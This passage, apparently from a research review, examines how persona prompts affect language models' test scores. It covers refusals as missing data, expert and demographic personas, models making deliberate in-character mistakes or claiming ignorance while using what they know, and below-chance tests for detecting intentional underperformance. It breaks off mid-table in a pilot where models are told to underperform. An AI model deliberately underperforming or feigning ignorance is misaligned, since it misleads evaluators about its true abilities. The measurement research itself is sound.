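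Dropping the refused questions can bias the comparison, because the persona itself caused the refusals. The experiment depends on giving the persona and the baseline the same questions, so that only the persona can explain a difference in scores. Once researchers drop the refused questions, the persona has affected which questions count as well as how the model answers them. If the model refused the questions it was most likely to get wrong, dropping them would raise its average score even though its answers were no better.

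Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance of observing a result depends on what the result would have been. Refusals probably fit this description. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) discusses the problem for business data such as customer ratings, and notes that some classical corrections need strong assumptions about why the data are missing.

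Even comparing only the questions answered in both conditions can mislead if refusal depends on how a particular attempt goes. Suppose the model works out a certain type of question on half of its attempts and gets stuck on the other half. At baseline, it guesses among four options when stuck, so it is right 62.5 percent of the time. Under the persona, it refuses when stuck. On the questions answered in both conditions, the model then scores 100 percent with the persona and 62.5 percent without it, although it reasons equally well in both.

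Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, reports a real case of this kind, with unfinished attempts instead of refusals. An AI agent was given 60 bioinformatics problems, with limits on time and on the amount of text it could process. In the first of three runs, it solved 36 problems with a plain "helpful assistant" prompt and 29 with a long profile of an expert bioinformatician. Among the attempts that finished within the limits, the success rates were almost identical, at 36 of 41 and 29 of 33. Kassis warns against concluding from this that the profile left the agent's reasoning intact and only made it hit the limits more often, because the profile affected which attempts finished.

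### What the missing answers could have been

The refused questions have no answers, but their possible effect on the score is limited. In the first version of the example, the persona has 58 right answers and 30 refusals. If the model had answered every question, it could have got anywhere from none to all of those 30 right, so its score would have been between 58 and 88. The baseline score of 70 lies inside that range, so these results do not show a loss. They are compatible with anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 18.

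In general, if S is the score with refusals counted as zero and r is the share of questions refused, the score without refusals must lie between S and S + r. The data show a loss only if S + r is below the baseline, which means that the drop in score has to be larger than the refusal rate. An equivalent test is to count the wrong answers. In the example, the baseline gives 30 wrong answers and the persona gives 12, so there is no sign that the persona made the model answer worse. (All of this ignores sampling error, which makes the range wider still.)

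For the 2023 experiment, the earlier rough estimate of a 65 percent baseline and a 35 percent relative drop gives a score of about 42 percent. For the physically disabled persona, refusals made up 58 percent of the errors, or about 33 of every 100 questions. If the model had answered those questions, it could have scored anywhere from 42 to 76 percent. By the same rule, the range for the religious persona is about 42 to 71 percent. Both ranges include the 65 percent baseline, so the overall scores do not establish that either persona made the model's answers worse.

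The race, gender and politics personas had smaller drops but far fewer refusals. With the same assumed baseline, any of them that scored more than about 4 points below it must have given more wrong answers than the baseline did. A modest drop for one of these personas can therefore be stronger evidence of worse answers than the large drops of the other two.

Researchers can narrow the range by making assumptions. For example, they can assume that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as the baseline did. In the example, the baseline got 12 of those 30 right, which brings the persona's score to 70. But this assumes that the persona has no effect on the refused questions, which is part of what the experiment is meant to test. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, leaves refusals out of its main analysis, then repeats the analysis with the most common answer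 to each question filled in. This is a useful way to check whether refusals affect a result, but agreement between the two analyses does not prove that either is right.

It is better to get the missing answers where possible. When Kassis tested the expert profiles on SuperGPQA, a set of hard science questions, technical faults often cut off the model's replies to the short baseline prompt. On the first pass, the model answered 54.0 percent of the questions correctly with the baseline prompt and 71.6 percent with the matching expert profile. After the failed requests were repeated, the scores were 71.4 percent with the baseline and 72.2 percent with the profile, so nearly all the apparent benefit had come from missing replies. Repeating a request may not help with a refusal, since the model may refuse again.

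### How exams treat blank answers

Exam designers have long faced a similar problem when candidates leave questions blank. Most exams give no marks for a blank. Until 2016, the SAT, an American university entrance test, also took off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a five-option question, so that blind guessing would gain nothing on average. With four options, the equivalent penalty is a third of a point. In the example, the baseline would get 70 minus 10, or 60, and the persona would get 58 minus 4, or 54, which shrinks the gap from 12 points to 6.

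Another approach is to give each question left blank the credit a random guess would earn on average, as the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of American schoolchildren, has done. The persona's 30 refusals would then add 7.5 points, bringing its score to 65.5.

Both methods score a blank as if the candidate could only have guessed, so the persona still falls below the baseline. This assumption is reasonable for a pupil who wants a high mark, but a model playing a religious person may decline a chemistry question that it could have answered. In the example, the model would have got 12 of the 30 refused questions right.

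Item response theory, the statistical method behind many large tests, can treat unanswered questions as ones the candidate never saw. It then estimates ability from the remaining answers, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. This would give the correct result in the example, because the ten hard questions the model attempted are typical of the 30 it refused. It would overestimate the model's ability if the model had refused exactly the questions it could not answer.

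### Demographic personas in newer models

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that the effects of personas on test accuracy can be small, uneven and hard to predict. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit that description, though few of them separate refusals from wrong answers.

Yin and Huang (2025) ran the closest successor to the 2023 experiment. In *DIF*, they gave eight open models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in school mathematics. Their baseline prompt described "a helpful American assistant" and told the model to embody that identity closely. They then inserted one of 21 demographic labels, such as "Hindu" or "Physically disabled", and left the rest of the prompt almost unchanged.

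The personas barely changed the scores of the two largest models. Llama 3.1 70B got 602 questions right at baseline and between 590 and 606 with the personas. Llama 3.3 70B got 597 at baseline and between 584 and 599 with them. The physically disabled persona, which had done badly on ChatGPT-3.5, got 601 right on Llama 3.1 and 597 on Llama 3.3.

The small Llama 3.2 3B fell from 302 right answers to 165 as a physically disabled person, 210 as an Asian person and 214 as a Jewish person. The questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 250 right. The model started only slightly above that, and losing its mathematical ability would lower its score only to about the level of chance. A score of 165 needs another explanation, such as refusals, unreadable answers or a tendency to avoid the right option. Yin and Huang do not say how many of the errors were refusals.

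Some personas raised scores. On Llama 3.1 8B, 17 of the 21 personas beat the baseline, and only the female, male, straight and able-bodied personas fell short of it. The physically disabled persona answered ten more questions correctly than the baseline. Yin and Huang's measure of bias counts gains and losses alike, so this model gets a worse fairness score than the older Llama 3 8B mainly because personas improved its results. Across the eight models, personas tended to change scores less when baseline accuracy was higher.

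Personas had similarly mixed effects on knowledge of a particular culture. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares ten personas with a baseline on questions about the Igbo people of Nigeria. Personas raised accuracy by an average of 10.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 points for GPT-4o mini, but lowered it for Llama 3.3 70B. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best persona, a professor, scored only 4.7 points higher than the worst, a widowed woman. Even the worst persona beat the baseline by about 8 points, so having a persona mattered more than which one it was. Among the frontier models, no two personas differed by more than 0.8 points.

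Some recent studies describe the user instead of giving the model a role. Since the model has no character to play, these studies help test whether mentioning an identity disrupts reasoning. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) told two models that they were helping a developer of a given nationality, gender and level of experience. The study used 18 such profiles and 1,055 programming problems.

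Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6 percent of the problems with no profile and 66.0 percent on average with one. All 18 profiles scored below the baseline, but every comparison used the same single baseline run. If that run scored slightly high by chance, all 18 profiles would look slightly harmful. Only one profile, a junior non-binary developer from India, had a statistically significant drop after correction for the number of comparisons. Gemini solved 78 problems only without this profile and 40 only with it.

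The other model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored higher with every profile, averaging 41.2 percent compared with 36.7 percent at baseline. It ran out of space before finishing its answer on 275 problems at baseline but on only 177 to 228 with a profile, mostly on hard problems. The published percentages appear to count unfinished answers as failures. Among finished answers alone, accuracy was about 50 percent at baseline and 51 percent with a profile, so most of the gain may come from the model finishing more often. That comparison is also uncertain, because the finished problems differ between conditions. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues list the missing answers as a possible source of bias.

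Negative effects also do not always follow the expected stereotype. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) reports consistent differences in how accurately two models predicted drug side effects across 25 social and demographic profiles. One model, a small medical version of Llama 3, was less accurate for users with postgraduate degrees or private insurance than for users with little education or unstable housing. If the model were simply treating disadvantaged people as less capable, it should have been less accurate for the second group.

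### Expert personas

Expert personas are a cleaner test of capability loss. An expert in mathematics has no reason to decline a mathematics question or to get it wrong to stay in character. If the score still falls, something else about the prompt has probably made the model less able to answer.

The largest of the recent studies, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), found little harm. It tested nine open models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. A persona with expertise in the task's subject helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best with moderately specialised experts, such as "an expert in ancient history" for a history question, which improved its results on 37 percent of the tasks and harmed none. Gemma 2 27B did worse on 22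 percent of the tasks with very narrow experts and better on 11 percent.

The same study reports drops of almost 30 percentage points from details that should not matter, such as a name or a favourite colour. For each task, Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared the baseline with the worst of 12 names or the worst of six colours, and the worst of 12 results will usually look bad even if names have no effect. Chance could easily produce a drop of two or three points this way, though hardly one of 30. A separate analysis that did not pick out the worst cases also found significant losses from names and colours on average. Because a program extracted the answers by pattern matching, some of the largest drops could still come from answers it failed to read.

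Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, reached a more negative conclusion from six models. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6 percent without a persona to 68.0 percent with the shortest expert descriptions and 66.3 percent with the longest. In one example, they asked Mistral-7B for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. The model correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but miscounted the possible outcomes with a mathematics expert persona. No competent mathematician would make that mistake, so it does not look like role-play, although a single example could be due to chance.

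Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, but they did not test this directly. They also matched expert personas to broad categories such as writing, coding and the humanities, whereas Luz de Araujo and colleagues matched theirs to the subject or even the individual question, which may partly explain the different results. On open-ended questions about reasoning, coding and science, two models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 improved with every persona, whether or not its expertise was relevant. This suggests that the extra text in the prompt caused the improvement.

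Kassis's main experiment controlled for this possibility. The profiles came from a collection of 503 published by Kassis's company, which had good reason to hope they would help. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 4,488 questions from nine science tests under five prompts: a plain baseline, a full profile of a relevant profession, the opening sentence of that profile, a general guide to scientific rigour, and a profile from an unrelated field. The relevant profile scored 0.6 points below the baseline, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 points below to 0.2 above, and 0.3 points below the unrelated profile. Missing answers are very unlikely to have hidden a larger effect, because Kassis had to leave out only 43 of the original 4,531 questions.

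## Do models make mistakes on purpose to stay in character?

Unlike an expert persona, some personas give a model a reason to answer wrongly. A faithful portrayal of a small child, for example, includes a child's mistakes. If a model associates religious people with poor knowledge of chemistry, its wrong answers as "a religious person" could also be part of the portrayal. The wording of the 2023 experiment makes this a serious possibility. However, researchers who have since tried to make models play less capable characters have mostly found that the models keep answering correctly.

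### Did the 2023 instructions ask for mistakes?

Gupta and colleagues used three instructions, and in one of them they asked the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities". They chose the three from ten candidates by checking whether the model correctly reported its persona's age, religion, hair colour and similar facts. They did not use the plainest candidate, "You are {persona}", in the main experiment, so we don't know whether it would have lowered the scores as much.

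The best evidence that the model was adjusting its answers to the character comes from a test that added a profession to each persona. For history questions, "a physically disabled person" became "a physically disabled historian", and the able-bodied persona became a historian too. The table compares this with two other additions. One was an instruction to make every effort to answer "while staying within the scope of this role", and the other described each persona as "an expert in the subject". The figures are relative accuracy gaps between the two personas, in percent. A negative figure means the disabled or religious persona did better.

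| Subject | Nothing added | "Within the scope of this role" | "An expert in the subject" | Named profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Able-bodied vs physically disabled** | | | | |
| High school world history | 70.6 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 2.5 |
| Professional law | 41.7 | 51.6 | 35.8 | 0.5 |
| College mathematics | 37.5 | 34.5 | 65.8 | 9.2 |
| College physics | 26.1 | −4.0 | 21.7 | 12.0 |
| **Atheist vs religious** | | | | |
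| College physics | 57.7 | 88.3 | 41.6 | 9.9 |
| High school chemistry | 56.3 | 75.5 | 31.1 | 1.9 |
| Machine learning | 53.7 | 86.1 | 23.7 | −9.4 |
| College computer science | 43.9 | 81.4 | −17.4 | 3.4 |

Naming the profession cut the average disability gap from 44 to 6 percent and the average religion gap from 53 to 1 percent. The prompt still mentioned the disability or the religion, so the mention alone probably was not disrupting the model's reasoning. A more natural explanation is that the model had treated a disabled person as someone who would not know much history, whereas a historian would. The reminder to stay within the role made little difference to the disability gap, but it widened the religion gap to 83 percent, which supports the same explanation.

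Refusals complicate this, because a disabled historian has less reason either to get a history question wrong or to decline it, and the accuracy gaps in this test include both wrong answers and refusals. It is also unclear why "an expert in the subject" worked so much less well than "historian". If the model's answers depended only on what its character would know, the two wordings should have had similar effects, yet the disability gap stayed at 50 percent with the expert wording.

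The persona "a physically disabled religious person" scored higher than either "a physically disabled person" or "a religious person". This is also puzzling if the model was making mistakes to stay in character, because two supposed limitations should have lowered its score at least as much as one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that each identity offsets the other on questions where only one of them triggers a stereotype.

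Even if the model was only following instructions, its wrong answers would still reveal a stereotype. Unlike "a struggling undergraduate", the persona "a physically disabled person" doesn't mention any academic weakness, and physical disability doesn't limit what someone knows about world history, so the model had to add that limit itself. It also applied such limits selectively. Hardly anyone could do well on college-level tests in law, medicine, physics and programming, so a model that faithfully matched its character's abilities would have done badly as "a human" too. Yet with that persona, it scored about as well as with none.

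### A kindergartener takes A-levels

School roles set much clearer limits on what a character should know than religion or disability does. In September 2026, Sarapat and colleagues used them to build RoleCapBench, a set of 1,568 four-option exam questions, with 392 at each of four levels: elementary, intermediate, high school and A-level (the British exam that pupils usually take at 18). The six roles run from kindergarten student to university teacher. A kindergarten student should be able to answer none of the questions, a primary school student only the elementary ones, and a college student or teacher all of them. The researchers tested three small models that reason in writing before they answer: Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3.5-4B and OLMo-3-7B-Think. The models saw the questions and options but not the level.

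Naming the role barely changed the models' accuracy. Averaged over the six roles, Gemma got 88.4 percent of the questions right, compared with 89.0 percent with no role. Qwen and OLMo also stayed within a percentage point of their usual scores. In the kindergartener role, the three models got between 73 and 86 percent of the A-level questions right. Two larger versions of Gemma, with 26 and 31 billion weights, were no better at lowering their accuracy to fit the role.

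Before solving the earlier polynomial question as a kindergartener, Qwen wrote out reasoning that suggests why. The reasoning included the options of saying "I don't know" and calculating wrongly, but rejected both on the grounds that the user would want the right answer in a childish voice. It described the persona as "primarily about tone/speaking style".

Sarapat and colleagues then tried seven more forceful prompts. The table gives percentage accuracy on questions within the role's level, then on questions above it. A model that played the role perfectly would score high on the first and low on the second.

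| Prompt | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 91.2 / 84.4 | 93.1 / 89.8 | 88.1 / 81.1 |
| Role with its abilities and style described | 91.0 / 83.0 | 92.6 / 87.3 | 88.1 / 80.8 |
| Example of reasoning in role, with random guesses beyond it | 89.6 / 66.7 | 88.1 / 73.3 | 87.7 / 78.6 |
| Ban on knowledge beyond the role | 87.4 / 51.9 | 92.7 / 65.1 | 88.7 / 80.5 |
| "idk" for questions beyond the role | 78.8 / 37.2 | 92.0 / 43.4 | 87.8 / 80.2 |
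| The same, with a syllabus | 89.6 / 55.5 | 92.4 / 69.6 | 88.1 / 81.5 |
| Ban, with the start of the reasoning already written | 87.0 / 49.8 | 87.3 / 52.7 | 51.1 / 24.9 |
| The same, with a syllabus | 87.9 / 56.8 | 87.9 / 46.4 | 68.4 / 37.3 |

Describing what the character could and could not do lowered accuracy on questions above the role's level by less than three points. Telling the models to guess at random lowered it more, but none scored below 66 percent on those questions, whereas a model that fully obeyed would have scored about 25 percent. If each model guessed on some of the questions and answered the rest as well as before, Gemma guessed on about 30 percent, Qwen on about 25 percent and OLMo on about 4 percent.

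The larger drops are harder to interpret because "idk" scores zero, the same as a wrong letter. Gemma's accuracy fell from 84.4 to 37.2 percent under the "idk" prompt through a mix of refusals and wrong answers, and the published scores do not show how many there were of each. Some of its refusals or errors were also misplaced, since its accuracy on questions within the role fell by 12 points.

OLMo followed none of the prompts until the researchers wrote the start of its reasoning. Its accuracy on questions above the role's level then fell to 24.9 percent, but its accuracy on questions within the role's level also fell, from 88.1 to 51.1 percent. Missing answers can't explain this, because OLMo left out the final answer in only about 0.1 percent of its responses across all eight prompts. Sarapat and colleagues think OLMo refused too readily. A language model grader also rated its reasoning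 as much less coherent, which could mean that the prompt disrupted its reasoning. But the grader gave zero to responses without usable reasoning, so refusals would lower that score too.

RoleCapBench shows that a role alone rarely limits these models, but it provides less evidence about whether they can make a child's mistakes. The prompts that worked included instructions to stop, guess or say "idk", but none included an instruction to give the wrong answer that a child would give.

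### Asking for a bad student

Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, told seven models to play a middle school student who is weak at mathematics. They gave the models a list of difficulties, such as careless arithmetic, misread questions and second-guessing, and told them to "make realistic mistakes" and label each one in a comment. In a second version, the models then checked that their answers matched the student's level and revised them if necessary. The researchers used 100 school word problems and averaged three runs.

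| Model | No persona | Weak student | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 74.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results are a very clear case of in-character error. When playing a weak student, it got 74 percent of the problems right at first and 27 percent after reviewing its work, so it must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one on nearly half of the problems. It is very unlikely to have lost the ability to solve those problems, because it had just written down the correct answers.

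But most of the models played the role poorly. OpenAI o1 sounded hesitant and confused but still got 99 percent right. Shorter requests had even less effect, and the outputs were identical whether a single sentence described a student's performance in mathematics as above or below average. Showing the models an example of a weak student's wrong answer sometimes raised their accuracy, in Claude's case from 74 to 93 percent.

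GPT-3.5 Turbo lost less than two points when the prompt explicitly asked for mistakes. An earlier version, tested by Gupta and colleagues, lost more than a third of its accuracy when given the persona of a physically disabled person. The comparison is loose because the versions and tests differ. Still, it would be odd for a model to give wrong answers far more often as a character who has no reason to make mistakes than as one who does. This fits better with refusal as the main cause of the drop for that persona.

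Newer models have not become better at this by default. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared simulated Norwegian fifth-graders with 2,359 real pupils aged about 8 to 11, who had answered 750 questions about short texts. The real pupils in the comparison group got 68.7 percent right. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, got between 95.6 and 98.5 percent right, even though the prompt said that the student "may not always answer correctly". Translating the prompt into Norwegian made almost no difference.

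Balog and Bakken then told two of the models to get only about two in three questions right and to make realistic mistakes on the harder ones. Llama 3.3 70B kept scoring about 96 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite complied and came within about seven points of the pupils' average. Whether a model makes mistakes on request therefore depends heavily on the model, and we can infer little from that ability about how often a model makes deliberate mistakes without being asked.

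Models played children more convincingly in an older study, *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024). The experiments, run in 2023, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. In one task, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard, his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out, and the child has to say where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, because they don't yet take into account that Maxi didn't see the chocolate being moved. Both models gave more correct answers as the stated age rose. GPT-4 followed the real pattern of development more closely, though it was sometimes too accurate.

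This task may have been unusually easy to role-play. Psychology textbooks describe exactly which wrong answer a three-year-old gives and why, so the models' training data probably covered it many times. The models had much less information about the errors a fifth-grader would make on a particular Norwegian text. The format may also have helped, since the simplest prompt asked the models to continue a transcript of a parent and child talking. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue that the training that turns a model into an assistant pulls it towards one consistent voice. They found that models without this training were better at predicting what people write in conversations. They did not test exam mistakes, but the same pull could help explain why so many assistants solve the problem correctly in a child's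 voice.

### Characters who say they don't know

A model can also claim ignorance and still use what it knows. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, told personas they had never heard of certain obscure products, substances and organisations. When asked whether they knew the items, the personas said no all 96 times on each of two models. The researchers also had personas rate real items and invented ones with similar names, such as psyllium husk (a dietary fibre) and "Psyllyer humb".

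The personas should have had no reason to prefer the real items, but across five models they rated those with a good record 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts on a seven-point scale, and household chemicals with a bad record 0.57 points lower. The real names may contain hints that the invented ones lack, and Lee and colleagues did not test people who had really never heard of the items. Even so, the ratings suggest that a convincing "I've never heard of it" is weak evidence that the model isn't using what it knows. Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar mismatch between assertions and internal states when models played historical characters.

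Exams depend on knowledge stored in a model's weights, but models have similar trouble ignoring facts in the prompt. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote scenes in which a character is present when someone says where an object is, but can't hear or understand the speech. A companion then asks the character about it. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place, so lucky guesses can be subtracted. Eleven open-weight models revealed the hidden facts in most replies, at rates 67 points above the guessing rate when the speech was in a foreign language and 72 points above it when the speech was out of earshot. When asked directly, most of the models could correctly state what the character had heard or understood, but this knowledge wasn't enough to stop them from revealing the facts in the role-play.

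The most capable models did much better. Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed within nine points of the guessing rate. But their results sometimes depended on prompt details that should not matter. When Zhang changed the layout of the scene, the description of the character and two other features, Gemini 3.1 Pro's distance from the guessing rate went from 0 to 21 points. A current model may therefore play a limited character well in one study and badly in another.

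The only reliable fix Zhang found was to leave out whatever the character could not perceive, which stopped the leakage completely. Balog and Bakken did something similar with their simulated fifth-graders by having the model pick four facts from the text and then answer from those facts alone. This brought all six models to within 3 to 13 points of the real pupils' average. The models had not become better at playing a character, since they mostly got questions wrong because they no longer had the text. Researchers can't do the same with most exam subjects, because they can't temporarily remove knowledge of chemistry, for example, from a model's weights.

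### What in-character errors look like

In-character errors should become more common as the prompt puts more weight on matching the character's ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed this pattern, with its score falling from 99 to 74 to 27 percent. Refusals can increase for the same reason, so the count should include only wrong answers to questions the model attempted. More forceful prompts are also usually longer, and the extra text might itself disrupt the model's reasoning. A fair comparison would add the same amount of text about the character's voice or clothes, which should not affect the character's knowledge.

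A model that is acting should also do as well as usual on questions its character could answer. In RoleCapBench, Gemma and Qwen mostly did so under the strictest prompts. But questions above a child's level are also harder, so a model that reasons badly would lose more points on them too. School roles therefore can't separate acting from lost ability very well.

Characters who know some subjects and not others are more useful here. The religious persona in the 2023 experiment lost 69 percent of its accuracy in college chemistry but only 11 percent in high school world history. The physically disabled persona lost 64 percent in the same history test. Since both personas got the same history questions, difficulty can't explain the gap. The model seems to have assumed that religious people know some history and disabled people don't. The stereotype shaped the scores, but because these figures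 include refusals, they don't show whether it did so through wrong answers.

Finally, the errors should resemble those of real people like the character, which a realistic average score does not guarantee. Balog and Bakken measured the correlation between how hard each question was for simulated pupils and how hard it was for real Norwegian ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Two separate groups of real pupils had a correlation of 0.90. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got a third of the questions wrong, as instructed, but its correlation with the real pupils was only 0.34, so its mistakes did not closely resemble theirs. Random guessing had a higher correlation, 0.41, probably because questions that required several correct choices were hard for guessers and children alike.

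The choice of wrong option is even more informative. In the earlier question about the coat that goes up and then down by 20 percent, a child is likely to say that the price ends up the same. Suppose a persona adds 39 wrong answers on questions like this, each with three wrong options. Random slips would put about 13 on each option. If 30 fall on the option that children usually choose, imitation becomes more likely. But models learn from human writing, so they may make common human mistakes without imitating anyone. The researcher would therefore need to check which wrong options the same model chooses with no persona. If it already favours the child's answer whenever it gets a question wrong, the pattern is only weak evidence of imitation.

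Religious people don't make a typical set of errors in chemistry, so nobody can check whether a model playing a religious person has copied them. For personas like this, researchers can only compare the model's errors with the model's own apparent stereotype of the group, so even a perfect match would leave some doubt.

### When imitated bad reasoning produces the answer

The hardest case to classify is a model that imitates careless thinking and then follows it to a wrong answer. Senthil Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. The simulated student adds 3 + 3 + 3, gets 8, labels this as a careless error and corrects it to 9. It then adds five nines and gives 44 as its answer, with no label to show that this second error was intentional.

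The model may have chosen a wrong answer from the start and written steps to fit it. But it may also have written a mistake into the working because careless pupils make mistakes, then calculated correctly from there. In that case, it didn't decide to get the question wrong.

So far, we have defined an error as in character only if the model could have answered correctly in the same context. Whether an error meets this definition can depend on which point in the answer we consider. Before the first mistake, the context contains only the persona and the question, and the model may be able to solve it. Afterward, the context also contains the model's own false statement, which may mislead it even if it is now trying to answer correctly. A model can therefore make the first mistake by imitating the persona and then be unable to recover.

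Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, provide some evidence on whether models can recover from a wrong answer given in character. They told seven models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer to a mathematics problem, then gave them feedback from a teacher. Some feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, some addressed another plausible misconception from the same area of mathematics, and some said only that the answer was wrong. A real student should benefit most from the first kind. On arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B corrected itself 96, 94 and 93 percent of the time, so the kind of feedback made almost no difference.

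In another version, the models first explained how they had reached the wrong answer. Several of them wrote coherent reasoning based on the right misconception, but they still abandoned it and found the correct answer after the feedback, whether or not the teacher had addressed that misconception. Do and colleagues conclude that the models were solving the problems again from their own knowledge.

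Two things limit how far this applies to exams. The feedback told the models that something was wrong, whereas a model taking an exam gets no such warning. And the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, corrected itself only 59 percent of the time on the arithmetic problems when the teacher just said that the answer was wrong. It may have been stuck in its own bad reasoning, or unable to solve some of the problems in the first place. After further training on examples of students who stuck to their misconceptions, a small Qwen model became much more likely to correct itself only when the feedback was relevant. A model trained this way might keep making a mistake long after an ordinary assistant would have corrected it.

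Imitated carelessness could also lower scores a lot even if it is barely noticeable in any single response. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a model that isn't using a persona gets each step right 98 percent of the time. If it never catches its mistakes, it solves about 90 percent of such problems. If a careless style lowers its accuracy on each step to 90 percent, it solves only 59 percent. On one-step problems, the same change lowers the score by just 8 points. A drop that grows with the number of steps would therefore fit imitated bad reasoning better than simply choosing the wrong option, although any other cause of sloppy work would produce the same pattern.

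The mistakes are part of the performance if they stop once the prompt makes clear that only correctness counts, with the persona still in place. If they continue, the persona has made the model worse at solving the problem, and the result is capability loss even though it began as an impression of a careless child.

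## What does forcing the model to choose an answer show?

Refusals leave gaps in exam results, and telling a model to answer doesn't always prevent them. Researchers can instead use a forced-answer format, which limits the model's response to one of the listed options, so every question gets an answer. In principle, this format can also reveal a model that recognises the right answers and avoids them, because it would score worse than one that guessed.

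### Why a score below chance is revealing

Clinical psychologists use the same idea to catch people who fake memory loss, deafness or colour blindness. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual test, in which each question has one right and one wrong answer and people must guess if they don't know. A person with a real impairment gets about half the questions right. A person who is faking often picks the wrong answer on purpose and scores well below half, which requires knowing the right answers.

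The same reasoning applies to an exam with more options. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions has an expected score of 25. The standard deviation, or how far guessers' scores typically fall from 25, is √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. A score of 14 is about 2.5 standard deviations below 25, and a guesser would score 14 or lower only about once in 185 exams.

The *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* (Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues, 2021) concludes that scores significantly below chance indicate "a willful avoidance of the correct response". It also warns that someone who passes a test of this kind may still have given invalid answers.

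Forced-choice tests miss many people who fake an impairment. In the laboratory studies that Orthey and colleagues review, only about 40 percent of people told to fake one reported using strategies such as choosing wrong answers. Another 45 to 50 percent mixed right and wrong answers so that their score would look like chance. The test therefore caught only 40 to 60 percent of the fakers, although it cleared about 95 percent of genuine performers. The choice of test also matters. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) compared three tests on 1,032 people in forensic assessments. On two of them, sections that seemed harder produced more below-chance scores, perhaps because failure looks more believable there.

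A model taking an exam has to avoid many of the answers it knows before its score falls below chance. Suppose it knows 60 of 100 answers on a four-option test and guesses on the other 40, which gives a baseline score of 70. To score 14, when guessing on every question would average 25, it would have to avoid 56 of the 60 answers it knows. If it avoided half of them, it would score 40, which looks like an ordinary weak result. With ten options per question, a guesser gets 10 right on average, and a model that avoided every answer it knew would still get about 4 right by luck. That is only two standard deviations below chance, so a ten-option test needs many more than 100 questions to detect avoidance reliably.

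A model can play a character who is bad at chemistry without scoring below chance. If a persona lowers the score from 70 to 42, as in the earlier example, the model could have made every extra mistake on purpose and still scored far above chance. The absence of below-chance scores is therefore weak evidence against the model making mistakes to stay in character.

Even a score below chance doesn't always mean that the model recognised the right answers. A pupil who believes that the two price changes in the coat question cancel out will choose the wrong option every time, and an honest pupil could score below chance on an exam full of questions like this. When there are more than two options, a model can also avoid the right answer without knowing which it is, by picking an obviously wrong option.

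Refusals can also push a score below chance if they count as zero. In Yin and Huang's study, the physically disabled persona scored 165 out of 1,000, more than six standard deviations below chance. But a model that left 340 questions unanswered and guessed on the other 660 would get the same expected score. Inferences from a below-chance score only work if the model answers every question or the researcher counts only the questions it attempted.

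### Telling models to do badly

In an April 2026 pilot, Cacioli tested whether language models score below chance when told to underperform. Cacioli fixed the predictions and analysis in advance. Three small models answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 trials. The models had to reply with a single letter and no explanation.

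The model was given four kinds of instruction. In the first, it was asked for an honest attempt. In the second, it was told to "deliberately underperform" and answer as if it were much weaker. In the third, it was warned that the test was high-stakes but not asked to make mistakes, and its accuracy stayed close to the honest baseline. The fourth had three versions, each used for about 167 questions per subject. The model had to answer as a struggling undergraduate, answer as a contrarian, or pick the option least likely to be correct. The table gives the percentage of right answers. Random guessing would score 10 percent.

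| Model and subject | Honest | Told to underperform | Struggling undergraduate | Contrarian | Least likely option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | | |
| Physics | 27.4 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 10.8 |
| Law | 26.4 | 15.6 | 25.1 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
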